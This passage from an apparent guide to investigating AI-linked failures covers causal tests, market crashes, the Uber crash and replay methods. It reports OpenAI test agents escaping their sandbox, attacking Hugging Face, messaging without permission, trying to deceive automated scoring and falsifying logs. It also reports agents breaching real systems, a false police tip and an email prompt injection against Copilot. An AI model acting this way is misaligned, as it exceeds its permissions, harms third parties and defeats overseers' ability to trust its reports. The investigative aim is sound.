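| Capability | An agent system using an unknown model | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
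| Adversary | Unknown | Agents under test at OpenAI, with no human attacker |

OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted it to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the same cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. If Hugging Face had kept the attack secret, or if OpenAI had cancelled the keys without contacting Hugging Face, each company might have continued to investigate only half of the incident.

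### How the three accounts fit together

Three groups have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July covers what the agents did to its systems and includes code and log entries. OpenAI's 37-page report of 26 August covers events inside the company from May onwards. On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

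The accounts agree that agents OpenAI was testing left their test environment, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well in the test. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. They attribute about 95 percent of the agents involved to the research model and 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune in July that the company had named only two of the models involved, but OpenAI's August report says there were only two.

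The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in its first statement. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Either motive would lead an agent to search for files about the test, so the two would look much the same from outside. Investigators without access to an agent's reasoning should therefore treat their conclusions about its purpose as provisional, even when they have identified the agent correctly.

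The reports also seem to disagree about false records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These entries were all small tests and easy to recognise, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, and neither report explains the difference.

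An agent's log can still be useful in an infrastructure inquiry if a few entries are false, because investigators can compare it with records the agent could not change, such as those at a substation or an exchange. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face's platform logs provided this check for events on its own systems. No such outside record exists for most of what happened inside OpenAI, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's data for those events. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings, but a contractor hired by the company under investigation provides less assurance than an outside record.

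### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first offered the three researchers two days on its premises at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

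To find out how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had small gaps, and the data covered only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 actions for which OpenAI recovered the true time.

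OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the later break-in to its own systems, the causes in training, and the quality of its own investigation. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn even from its own researchers.

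In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Fortune criticised these terms and asked why about 10 percent of the agents' logs had not been preserved. Wijk and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to resets of the agents' temporary machines, but OpenAI could have stored the logs elsewhere. Fortune also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way.

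Some readers of the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* denied that it was independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. The researchers acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. OpenAI also provided more data when the researchers asked.

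The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the researchers warned this could weaken the investigation. The analysis agents missed some falsified entries and often accepted the attackers' view of events. One described an attacking agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. A future inquiry could reduce this risk by having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis and having people read every transcript on which the two models disagree.

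Despite these limits, the identification of OpenAI's models is about as secure as any public attribution of an AI system, because records at two companies match and OpenAI admitted something that damaged its reputation. The claims about motive and about events outside the permitted dates are weaker.

### When only the developer has the evidence

Anthropic's best-known attribution has no such support from a second company. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

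Anthropic could see the prompts and the accounts, so it was well placed to say which model acted and how much people contributed. The claim about China needed other evidence, and Anthropic stated it with high confidence without publishing the basis for it. Several security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details (such as server addresses and file hashes) that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Without them, outsiders could not check the claim, and a possible victim could not search its own logs. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original figure would have badly misled anyone using request speed to distinguish an agent from a person.

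None of this suggests that the report is false, since a developer may have good reasons to hold back details, such as protecting victims or keeping its detection methods secret. But an official inquiry should not treat the report as independently confirmed. The inquiry could ask the developer to show the evidence in confidence to a government agency or to at least one of the organisations attacked.

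In two cases from 2026, the affected organisations learned that an AI system was involved only months later, after the developers had found the activity in their own records. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

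In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to ask who had sent it. Anthropic published the case in October, and the police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable.

These two incidents show how an inquiry could miss an AI system, although neither caused an infrastructure failure. In the victim's records, the system's activity may look like an ordinary intrusion or a nuisance message, and the developer may not yet have searched its own records. After a large failure, investigators should therefore ask the major developers to search their logs, even if nothing yet suggests that an AI agent was involved. The request needs to include details such as server addresses, account names, and the exact times of suspicious commands. When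 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it knew that an AI agent had attacked the company but had no such details to compare with its own records. It made the connection three days later, when the two companies compared access keys.

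## Testing whether the AI's actions made the difference

An AI system can be active during a failure without having caused it. To find out whether the system's actions made a difference, investigators compare what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Investigators can't observe a counterfactual, so they estimate it from similar events, statistics or simulation.

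The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how hard it can be to test whether one system's actions made the difference, even with excellent data. The Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. UC Santa Cruz (2016) puts the temporary loss of market value at almost $1 trillion. The selling program at the centre of the inquiry was not an AI system, but investigators of an AI trader would face the same problems.

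### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price.

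A rule like this can make selling accelerate, because the program's own sales add to the volume that determines how much it sells next. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next, and if volume rises to 50,000, it tries to sell 4,500. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in buyers who would hold them. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

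The regulators' staff based this explanation on trading records, but they did not simulate the afternoon without the program. Their best comparison was an earlier sale of the same size by the same company, which took more than five hours and did not cause a crash. That suggests the speed of the sale mattered more than its size, although market conditions also differed. CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the market and buyers were becoming scarce.

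CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected the day after the report came out. It said that the fund company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Contracts sold during the recovery cannot have caused the fall, so only the first 35,000 could have contributed to it. The 5 percent figure is less persuasive, because a small share of sales can be decisive when hardly any buyers are left, and the program's earlier sales may be part of the reason so few were left. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

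### High-frequency traders and broken links

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently as prices fell. They had records of every E-mini trade over four days, including the accounts on both sides. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how those accounts had traded in the three days before the crash. They measured, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with the price. This relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling, although it did for slower traders who also acted as intermediaries.

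The 16 high-frequency trading accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total. Longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the difference.

The high-frequency traders could still have helped cause the crash despite this result, because traders who behave as usual can do so when the market is already weak. Similarly, in the payment-network example at the start of this reference, the AI agent behaved identically in both versions but was a but-for cause in only one. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid causal claims about such patterns because holdings and prices affect each other. They also had no data on orders that never led to a trade, so they could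 not see who had withdrawn offers to buy.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) examines the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it, or a close equivalent, where it is more expensive. If heavy selling pushes down the price of the E-mini, they buy it and sell the matching shares, which spreads the pressure over several markets. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

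That pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a sudden rush of orders could have both broken the links and driven down the prices. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". An earlier version of their paper dated the break between futures and shares to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. E-mini prices had been falling steeply since about 2:42, so this break may have deepened the fall but cannot have started it.

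### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the US authorities accused a new suspect, the London futures trader Navinder Sarao, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Sarao's program kept large sell orders several price steps away from the current price, which made it look as though heavy selling was coming. The CFTC said this had contributed to the crash.

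CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is an odd summary of the 2010 report, which located the large sale in the futures market. According to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*, the company was still willing to look at new evidence.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the allegation against Sarao with records of orders and trades, timed to the millisecond. They measured how E-mini prices moved on 34 trading days in the five seconds after sell orders outnumbered buy orders. Sarao's program typically added sell orders for 2,400 contracts. At the depth where he placed them, an imbalance of that size lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). Even if his orders had this effect every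 five seconds for two hours, they would have lowered the price by only about 19 basis points, compared with the fall of about 500 basis points in the crash.

However, this estimate is an average over mostly normal days, and a market that has almost run out of buyers may react much more strongly. The researchers consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, but say they can't rule it out. Other traders' programs might have checked for imbalances like the one he created and left the market when they found one. Only the trading firms had those programs, so no one else could rerun them to check. Investigators who can obtain an AI trader's exact model and inputs could at least replay its actions.

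Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. From 2:42:45, some trades in a large index fund reached the public price feed late, so the feed jumped between old and new prices. They counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which the fund's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents, and no more than one on any other day they studied. The confusing prices may have driven traders away, or the delays may only have been a result of the rush of trading.

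Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea did not settle whether the crash would have happened without him.

### A swing with no single cause and a typing error

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points and rebounded within twelve minutes, without any obvious news. To look for the cause, staff from five US agencies examined trading records that identified the participants. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), weak retail sales figures had come out an hour before the swing, too early to explain it. Investors' overall positions changed only modestly during the swing, and the data did not suggest that any large trade had directly caused it.

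The staff found that banks and trading firms had cut back the quantities they offered to buy and sell. A burst of cancelled orders had also slowed the futures exchange just before the swing, and firms traded with themselves more than usual during it. The staff could not establish whether the cancellations or the self-trading had any causal effect. The New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview* likewise found "no single cause for the abrupt moves".

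A finding that no single firm caused the swing can be correct. If twenty firms each withdraw a few orders, it may be that none of them alone could have prevented the swing by continuing to trade. But missing data can lead to the same finding, and the agencies described their data as incomplete. An inquiry should therefore state whether it found several small causes or lacked the data to identify a large one.

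The causal chain was much clearer on 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion. Some European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes.

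Fortune (2024) reports that the trader clicked through the last confirmation page without noticing the mistake, and that many of the staff who might have caught it were away for a public holiday. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £33.88 million, in addition to the FCA's penalty, for breaches that included inadequate controls on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The Citigroup sale was smaller in dollars than what Waddell & Reed's program had sold by the bottom of the 2010 crash. It was easier to investigate because investigators could use the firm's own records to trace one plainly abnormal order from the keyboard to the market. They also knew what the trader had meant to do, so they could ask what would have happened if the firm had sold $58 million instead of $1.4 billion. The right counterfactual was less clear for the 2010 crash. Investigators could have imagined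 Waddell & Reed selling nothing, selling more slowly, or stopping when the price fell, and each choice could give a different answer.

Choosing what to compare an AI trader's actions with is harder if nobody specified what it should have done. Investigators could compare them with doing nothing, or with what a human trader or the program it replaced would probably have done. They should state which comparison they used.

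### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose a market can absorb sales of up to 10,000 contracts a minute without crashing. Two AI traders each sell 12,000 in the same minute, and the market crashes. It would still have crashed if only one of them had sold, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though nothing else was wrong with the market.

Lawyers have a test for this problem, called the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An action is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. A's sale and the market's limited capacity form such a set, because together they were enough to cause the crash, and the limited capacity alone would not have been. The same is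 true of B's sale, so both sales are causes.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more formal definition of causation in 2005. Investigators list the relevant variables, write down how each depends on the others, and repeat the but-for test while holding some variables fixed. The definition counts both A's and B's sales as causes, because the crash depends on either one when the other is set to zero. Halpern's 2015 revision lets investigators hold variables only at their actual values. Under that version, A's and B's sales together are the cause, and each is part of it.

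The formal definition is most useful when one potential cause stops another from taking effect. Suppose A's sales crash the market, the exchange pauses trading, and B's order for 12,000 contracts arrives during the pause and never goes through. A still doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test, because without A there would have been no pause and B's order would have caused a crash. But if investigators hold fixed the fact that B's order never went through, there is no crash without A, so A counts as a cause under the formal definition.

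| Test | A and B sell together | B's order arrives during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| NESS | Both are causes | Only A is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl | Both are causes (2005), or parts of one cause (2015) | Only A is a cause |

These answers depend on how investigators describe the event. If they leave out whether B's order went through, the formal definition cannot distinguish the two situations. The example also assumes that everyone knows the market's limit is 10,000 contracts. In a real crash, investigators would be uncertain about the limit and could only estimate the probability that the AI's action made the difference.

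### The probability of necessity

Pearl also defined the probability of necessity, or PN. This is the probability that a failure would not have happened without a certain action, given that both the action and the failure did happen. Under two assumptions explained below, investigators can calculate it from two simpler probabilities:

PN = 1 − P(failure without the action) / P(failure with the action)

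Suppose investigators build a simulated market and start it from the orders recorded just before a crash. They run it 1,000 times with the AI trader and 1,000 times without it. The runs differ because other traders' orders arrive partly at random. The market crashes in 300 runs with the AI trader and in 40 without it, so PN is 1 − 0.04/0.30, or about 0.87. This means about 260 of the 300 crashes would not have happened without the AI trader. With this many runs, random variation alone gives PN a 95 percent range of roughly 0.82 to 0.90.

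This does not mean that the AI trader caused 87 percent of the fall in prices, or that its trading usually leads to a crash. The simulated market survived 700 of the 1,000 runs in which the trader took part. Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the trader would crash a market that would survive without it. In this example it is (0.30 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 0.27.

The formula for PN assumes that nothing else affects both whether the AI system acts and whether the failure happens. Historical data often violate this assumption. For example, an AI trader that sells whenever prices fall is more active on crash days even if its sales have no effect. A simulation avoids this problem because the investigators decide which runs include the trader.

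The formula also assumes that the action never prevents a failure. An AI trader could break this assumption by causing crashes in some markets and preventing them in others. To check, investigators can run each simulated market twice with the same random events, once with the trader and once without. Suppose that 35 of the 40 markets that crash without the trader also crash with it, and the trader prevents the other five crashes. Then 265 of the 300 crashes that occur with the trader depend on it, and PN is 0.88 instead of 0.87. If only this assumption fails, the true PN is at least as high as the formula's result.

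### When the simulator is wrong

The accuracy of the calculation depends on how closely the simulated market matches the real one. Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation to show how a large seller could have set off the 2010 crash. It contains ordinary traders and two high-frequency traders that sell when prices fall and buy when they rise. The researchers varied how often the ordinary traders acted and ran each version 100 times, with and without extra selling pressure. They did not calculate PN, but applying the formula to some of their results gives the last column below.

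| Chance that an ordinary trader acts at each step | Crashes without the large seller | Crashes with the large seller | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 11 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 53 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 0.13 |

When ordinary traders are scarce, this market usually crashes even without the large seller, so the seller rarely makes the difference. PN falls from 1.00 to 0.13 as one setting changes, and nobody measured the true value of that setting on 6 May 2010. A hundred runs are also too few to estimate PN precisely, since random variation alone gives the second row a 95 percent range of about 0.03 to 0.74.

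PN also depends on how the failure is defined. This model counts sudden rises as well as falls as crashes. Without the large seller, rises and falls are equally likely, so about half of the 11 crashes in the second row would be falls. If extra selling does not make sudden rises more common, at least 16 or 17 of the 22 crashes with the seller are falls. Counting only falls would then raise PN from 0.50 to at least 0.67.

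The model also leaves out the feature of the sell program that the regulators described in most detail, which is that it sold faster as volume rose. The simulated seller adds a fixed amount of selling pressure instead. The researchers call their model stylised and used it to show that their explanation was possible, which is much easier than estimating its probability.

Before investigators use a simulator to assess an AI trader, they should test it on days they did not use to build it. The simulated market should almost never crash on an ordinary day, and a mistaken order like Citigroup's should make it fall about as far as the real market did. Because real crashes are rare, several settings of the simulator may pass these tests. If so, investigators should report the range of the probability of necessity (PN) across all of them.

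Power grids are easier to simulate than markets because electricity follows known physical laws. The task force on the 2003 blackout could therefore calculate how large a cut in demand might have prevented it. Removing a trader from a market simulation is harder because the other traders may change their strategies in response.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do under different rules. In the example with a PN of 0.87, suppose the AI trader was selling shares for a client who would otherwise have used another broker's program. If the simulated client switches to that program, the market might crash in 210 of the 1,000 runs without the AI trader, instead of 40, which would lower PN to 0.30.

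Both figures can be correct. The higher one estimates whether the sale made the difference, and the lower one estimates whether using an AI trader for the sale, instead of the other program, made the difference. A regulator deciding whether to restrict AI traders would need the lower figure.

### Trading systems that learn

Trading systems that learn from experience make it harder to construct the counterfactual, because each system's behaviour depends partly on what the others did in the past. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let several such programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs came to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which raised their profits, although they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

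The researchers found two ways this could happen. In some markets, each program had learned that if it traded aggressively, the others would too. In others, poor results from aggressive trading had led all the programs to trade too cautiously. An investigator who saw only the programs' orders might suspect an agreement where there was none.

If investigators remove one learning program from a simulation at the moment of a crash, the others still behave in ways they learned while it was there. This is the right comparison for judging the effect of what the program did that day. To judge whether the market would have been safer if the program had never existed, investigators would have to retrain all the other programs without it. Because the retrained programs might behave differently each time, investigators would have to repeat the training many times before calculating PN.

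The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A model might do this with a few small trades when buyers are scarce. Its share of total sales, the measure CME relied on in 2010, could be tiny even if the crash would not have happened without those trades.

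### Many firms with the same model

The committee was also concerned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress. Suppose 40 investment firms use the same model, and each sells 500 contracts in the minute after a piece of bad news. The market can absorb 10,000, but the firms sell 20,000 and the market crashes. If any one firm had not sold, the other 39 would still have sold 19,500, enough to cause the crash, so no single firm is a but-for cause.

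Under the NESS test, all 40 firms are causes. Any 21 of them sold 10,500 contracts, which was just enough to crash the market, and each of those 21 was needed to pass the limit. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not distinguish a firm that sold alongside 39 others from one that crashed the market alone. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that does. They count how many other actions would have to change before the crash depended on a particular firm, add one, and divide one by the result. Here, 19 other firms would have to hold back, so each firm has a degree of responsibility of 1/20. (This measures its causal role, not how much it is to blame.)

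However, the shared model may be a but-for cause. If the firms had used 40 different models and only half the firms had sold in that minute, total sales would have stayed within the limit. The model's developer might never have placed an order, and no single firm's sales made a difference.

It is not yet clear how often AI traders would behave like this. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), repeated a laboratory trading experiment with language models in place of people. The models copied other traders less often than the human participants had and relied more on their own information. But the researchers could get them to follow the crowd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

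This is reassuring about imitation, but copies of a model may sell at the same time without imitating one another, because they read the same news and draw the same conclusion. Using models from different suppliers may not prevent this. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both gave a wrong answer, they gave the same one 60 percent of the time. The questions were not about trading, so the result shows that different models can share mistakes, but not that they would sell together.

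After a market crash, investigators would have to separate the effect of an AI model that many firms used from the effect of news that all of them received. They could start by comparing firms that used the model with similar firms that did not. If 36 of 40 firms with the model sold within a minute, compared with 12 of 40 others, the model would be a plausible explanation for the faster selling. But the model may have attracted cautious firms that would have sold quickly anyway.

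Investigators can address this problem with replays. They would run each firm's system on the inputs recorded that day, then run it again with a different model but the same instructions and data. If the firms still sell within the same minute, the news or their instructions probably explain the timing. If their sales spread out over ten minutes, the investigators can feed both selling patterns into a market simulator and compare how often each one ends in a crash.

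## Finding out why the system acted as it did

Investigators may know that a particular AI system's action led to the failure without knowing why the system took it. To find out, they can study the system's recorded inputs and outputs, replay the incident with the original or altered inputs, read the reasoning the model wrote at the time, or examine the numbers inside the model. Each of these methods can mislead, so it helps to start with a list of explanations to test.

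### Six possible explanations

Suppose an AI agent at a grid operator opens the circuit breaker on a healthy power line during a storm.

| Explanation | How it could have led to the open breaker | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A faulty sensor reported that the line was overheating | Readings from other instruments on the same line |
| Unclear instruction | The deployer told the agent to "isolate anything at risk" | The instruction, and replays with a clearer one |
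| Manipulated input | An outsider hid an order to open the breaker in a maintenance email | Everything the agent read, especially text from outside the company |
| Excessive permissions | The agent needed only to read measurements but could also operate breakers | Its access rights |
| Model error | The data and instruction were sound, but the model confused two line numbers | Replays with the same inputs |
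| Unintended goal | The agent had learned to reduce the number of alarms, and cutting off the line silenced one | Similar behaviour elsewhere, and attempts to hide it |

More than one explanation can be true. Excessive permissions explain why the agent could open the breaker but not why it did, so investigators who find them still need another explanation. Manipulated input is easy to miss because the harmful text may be in a document the agent was supposed to read. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs used hidden instructions in an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

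Investigators should be slow to conclude that the model erred, because model error could explain almost any harmful action. If they fail to find a bad sensor or a planted sentence, that may only mean they missed it.

### Reading the log of Uber's test car

The US investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 is a good model for reading an automated system's log. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber was testing with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

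| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the woman | System's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
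| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman when she was still about 107 metres away, but whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

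The system's design also explains the delay before braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, so in an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second. By then the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

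Investigators checked Uber's figures for the car's speed and movement against data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. They could not use the Volvo data to check how Uber's software had classified the woman, so they relied on Uber's records for that.

Volvo and Uber then simulated the crash with different software. Volvo estimated that its standard emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations that varied the woman's movements. Uber found that its own software from September 2018 would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. These results support the explanation from the log, but each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

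The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down from six seconds until about one second before the impact.

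The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention. It also listed the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Investigators could tell from the log why the car did not brake in time, but Uber had relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies.

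The investigators could explain so much because engineers had written the rules for discarding an object's history and delaying the brakes. They did not need to know how the software's internal calculations produced the label "bicycle". An AI agent built on a language model may have no such rules to read, so its inputs and outputs alone often fit several explanations. The log may also contain false entries, as some of the agents' transcripts did in the Hugging Face case.

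### Why a replay can come out differently

Investigators can then replay the incident, but a language model may not repeat what it did. It builds its output from tokens (words or pieces of words), and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses them. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should produce the same output.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He and colleagues gave an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

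The differences came from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server.

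Thinking Machines tested a fix that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fix was slower. In a separate test, the standard software took 26 seconds, while the fixed version took 55, or 42 after some improvement. Even with the fix, results can change with different hardware or software versions. If the server was not using the fix during the failure, investigators who add it later will get consistent replays, but these may all differ from what the agent originally did.

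Rounding is often a smaller problem than an unannounced model update, a replaced tool or a web page that has changed since the incident. Investigators can feed the agent the recorded replies from its tools and websites instead of live ones, but if it issues a command that it didn't issue during the incident, they have to simulate the reply.

### Replaying the incident hundreds of times

One replay proves little, so investigators can run many and count how often the action recurs. If the grid agent opens the breaker in 12 of 200 replays, the estimated rate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 10 percent.

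The substation's records have already established that the agent opened the breaker. The 6 percent rate estimates how likely it was to do so in that situation. If the agent faces the same situation 50 times in a year, and the occasions are independent, it has about a 95 percent chance of opening the breaker at least once. Even with a true rate of 3 percent, the chance would be 78 percent, so a deployer would be wrong to dismiss the action as a freak event.

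In September 2026, Anthropic used repeated replay to investigate incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In one incident, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the incident from that point, allowing up to ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. Reading only the original transcript could therefore lead an investigator to overestimate how reliably the model stops when it realises a target is real.

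The starting point of a replay also affects the result. If a replay begins halfway through a transcript, the model sees everything it has already done and may carry on. Anthropic tested the effect of reminding another of its models to stay within the task's limits. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. To find out why an agent began a course of action, investigators need to start the replay before the agent began it.

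### Changing one input at a time

Replays become more informative when investigators change one part of the input and count again. In the breaker example, they might get these results:

| Change to the recorded inputs | Replays in which the agent opens the breaker |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 200 |
| Correct the sensor reading | 11 of 200 |
| Give a clearer instruction | 5 of 200 |
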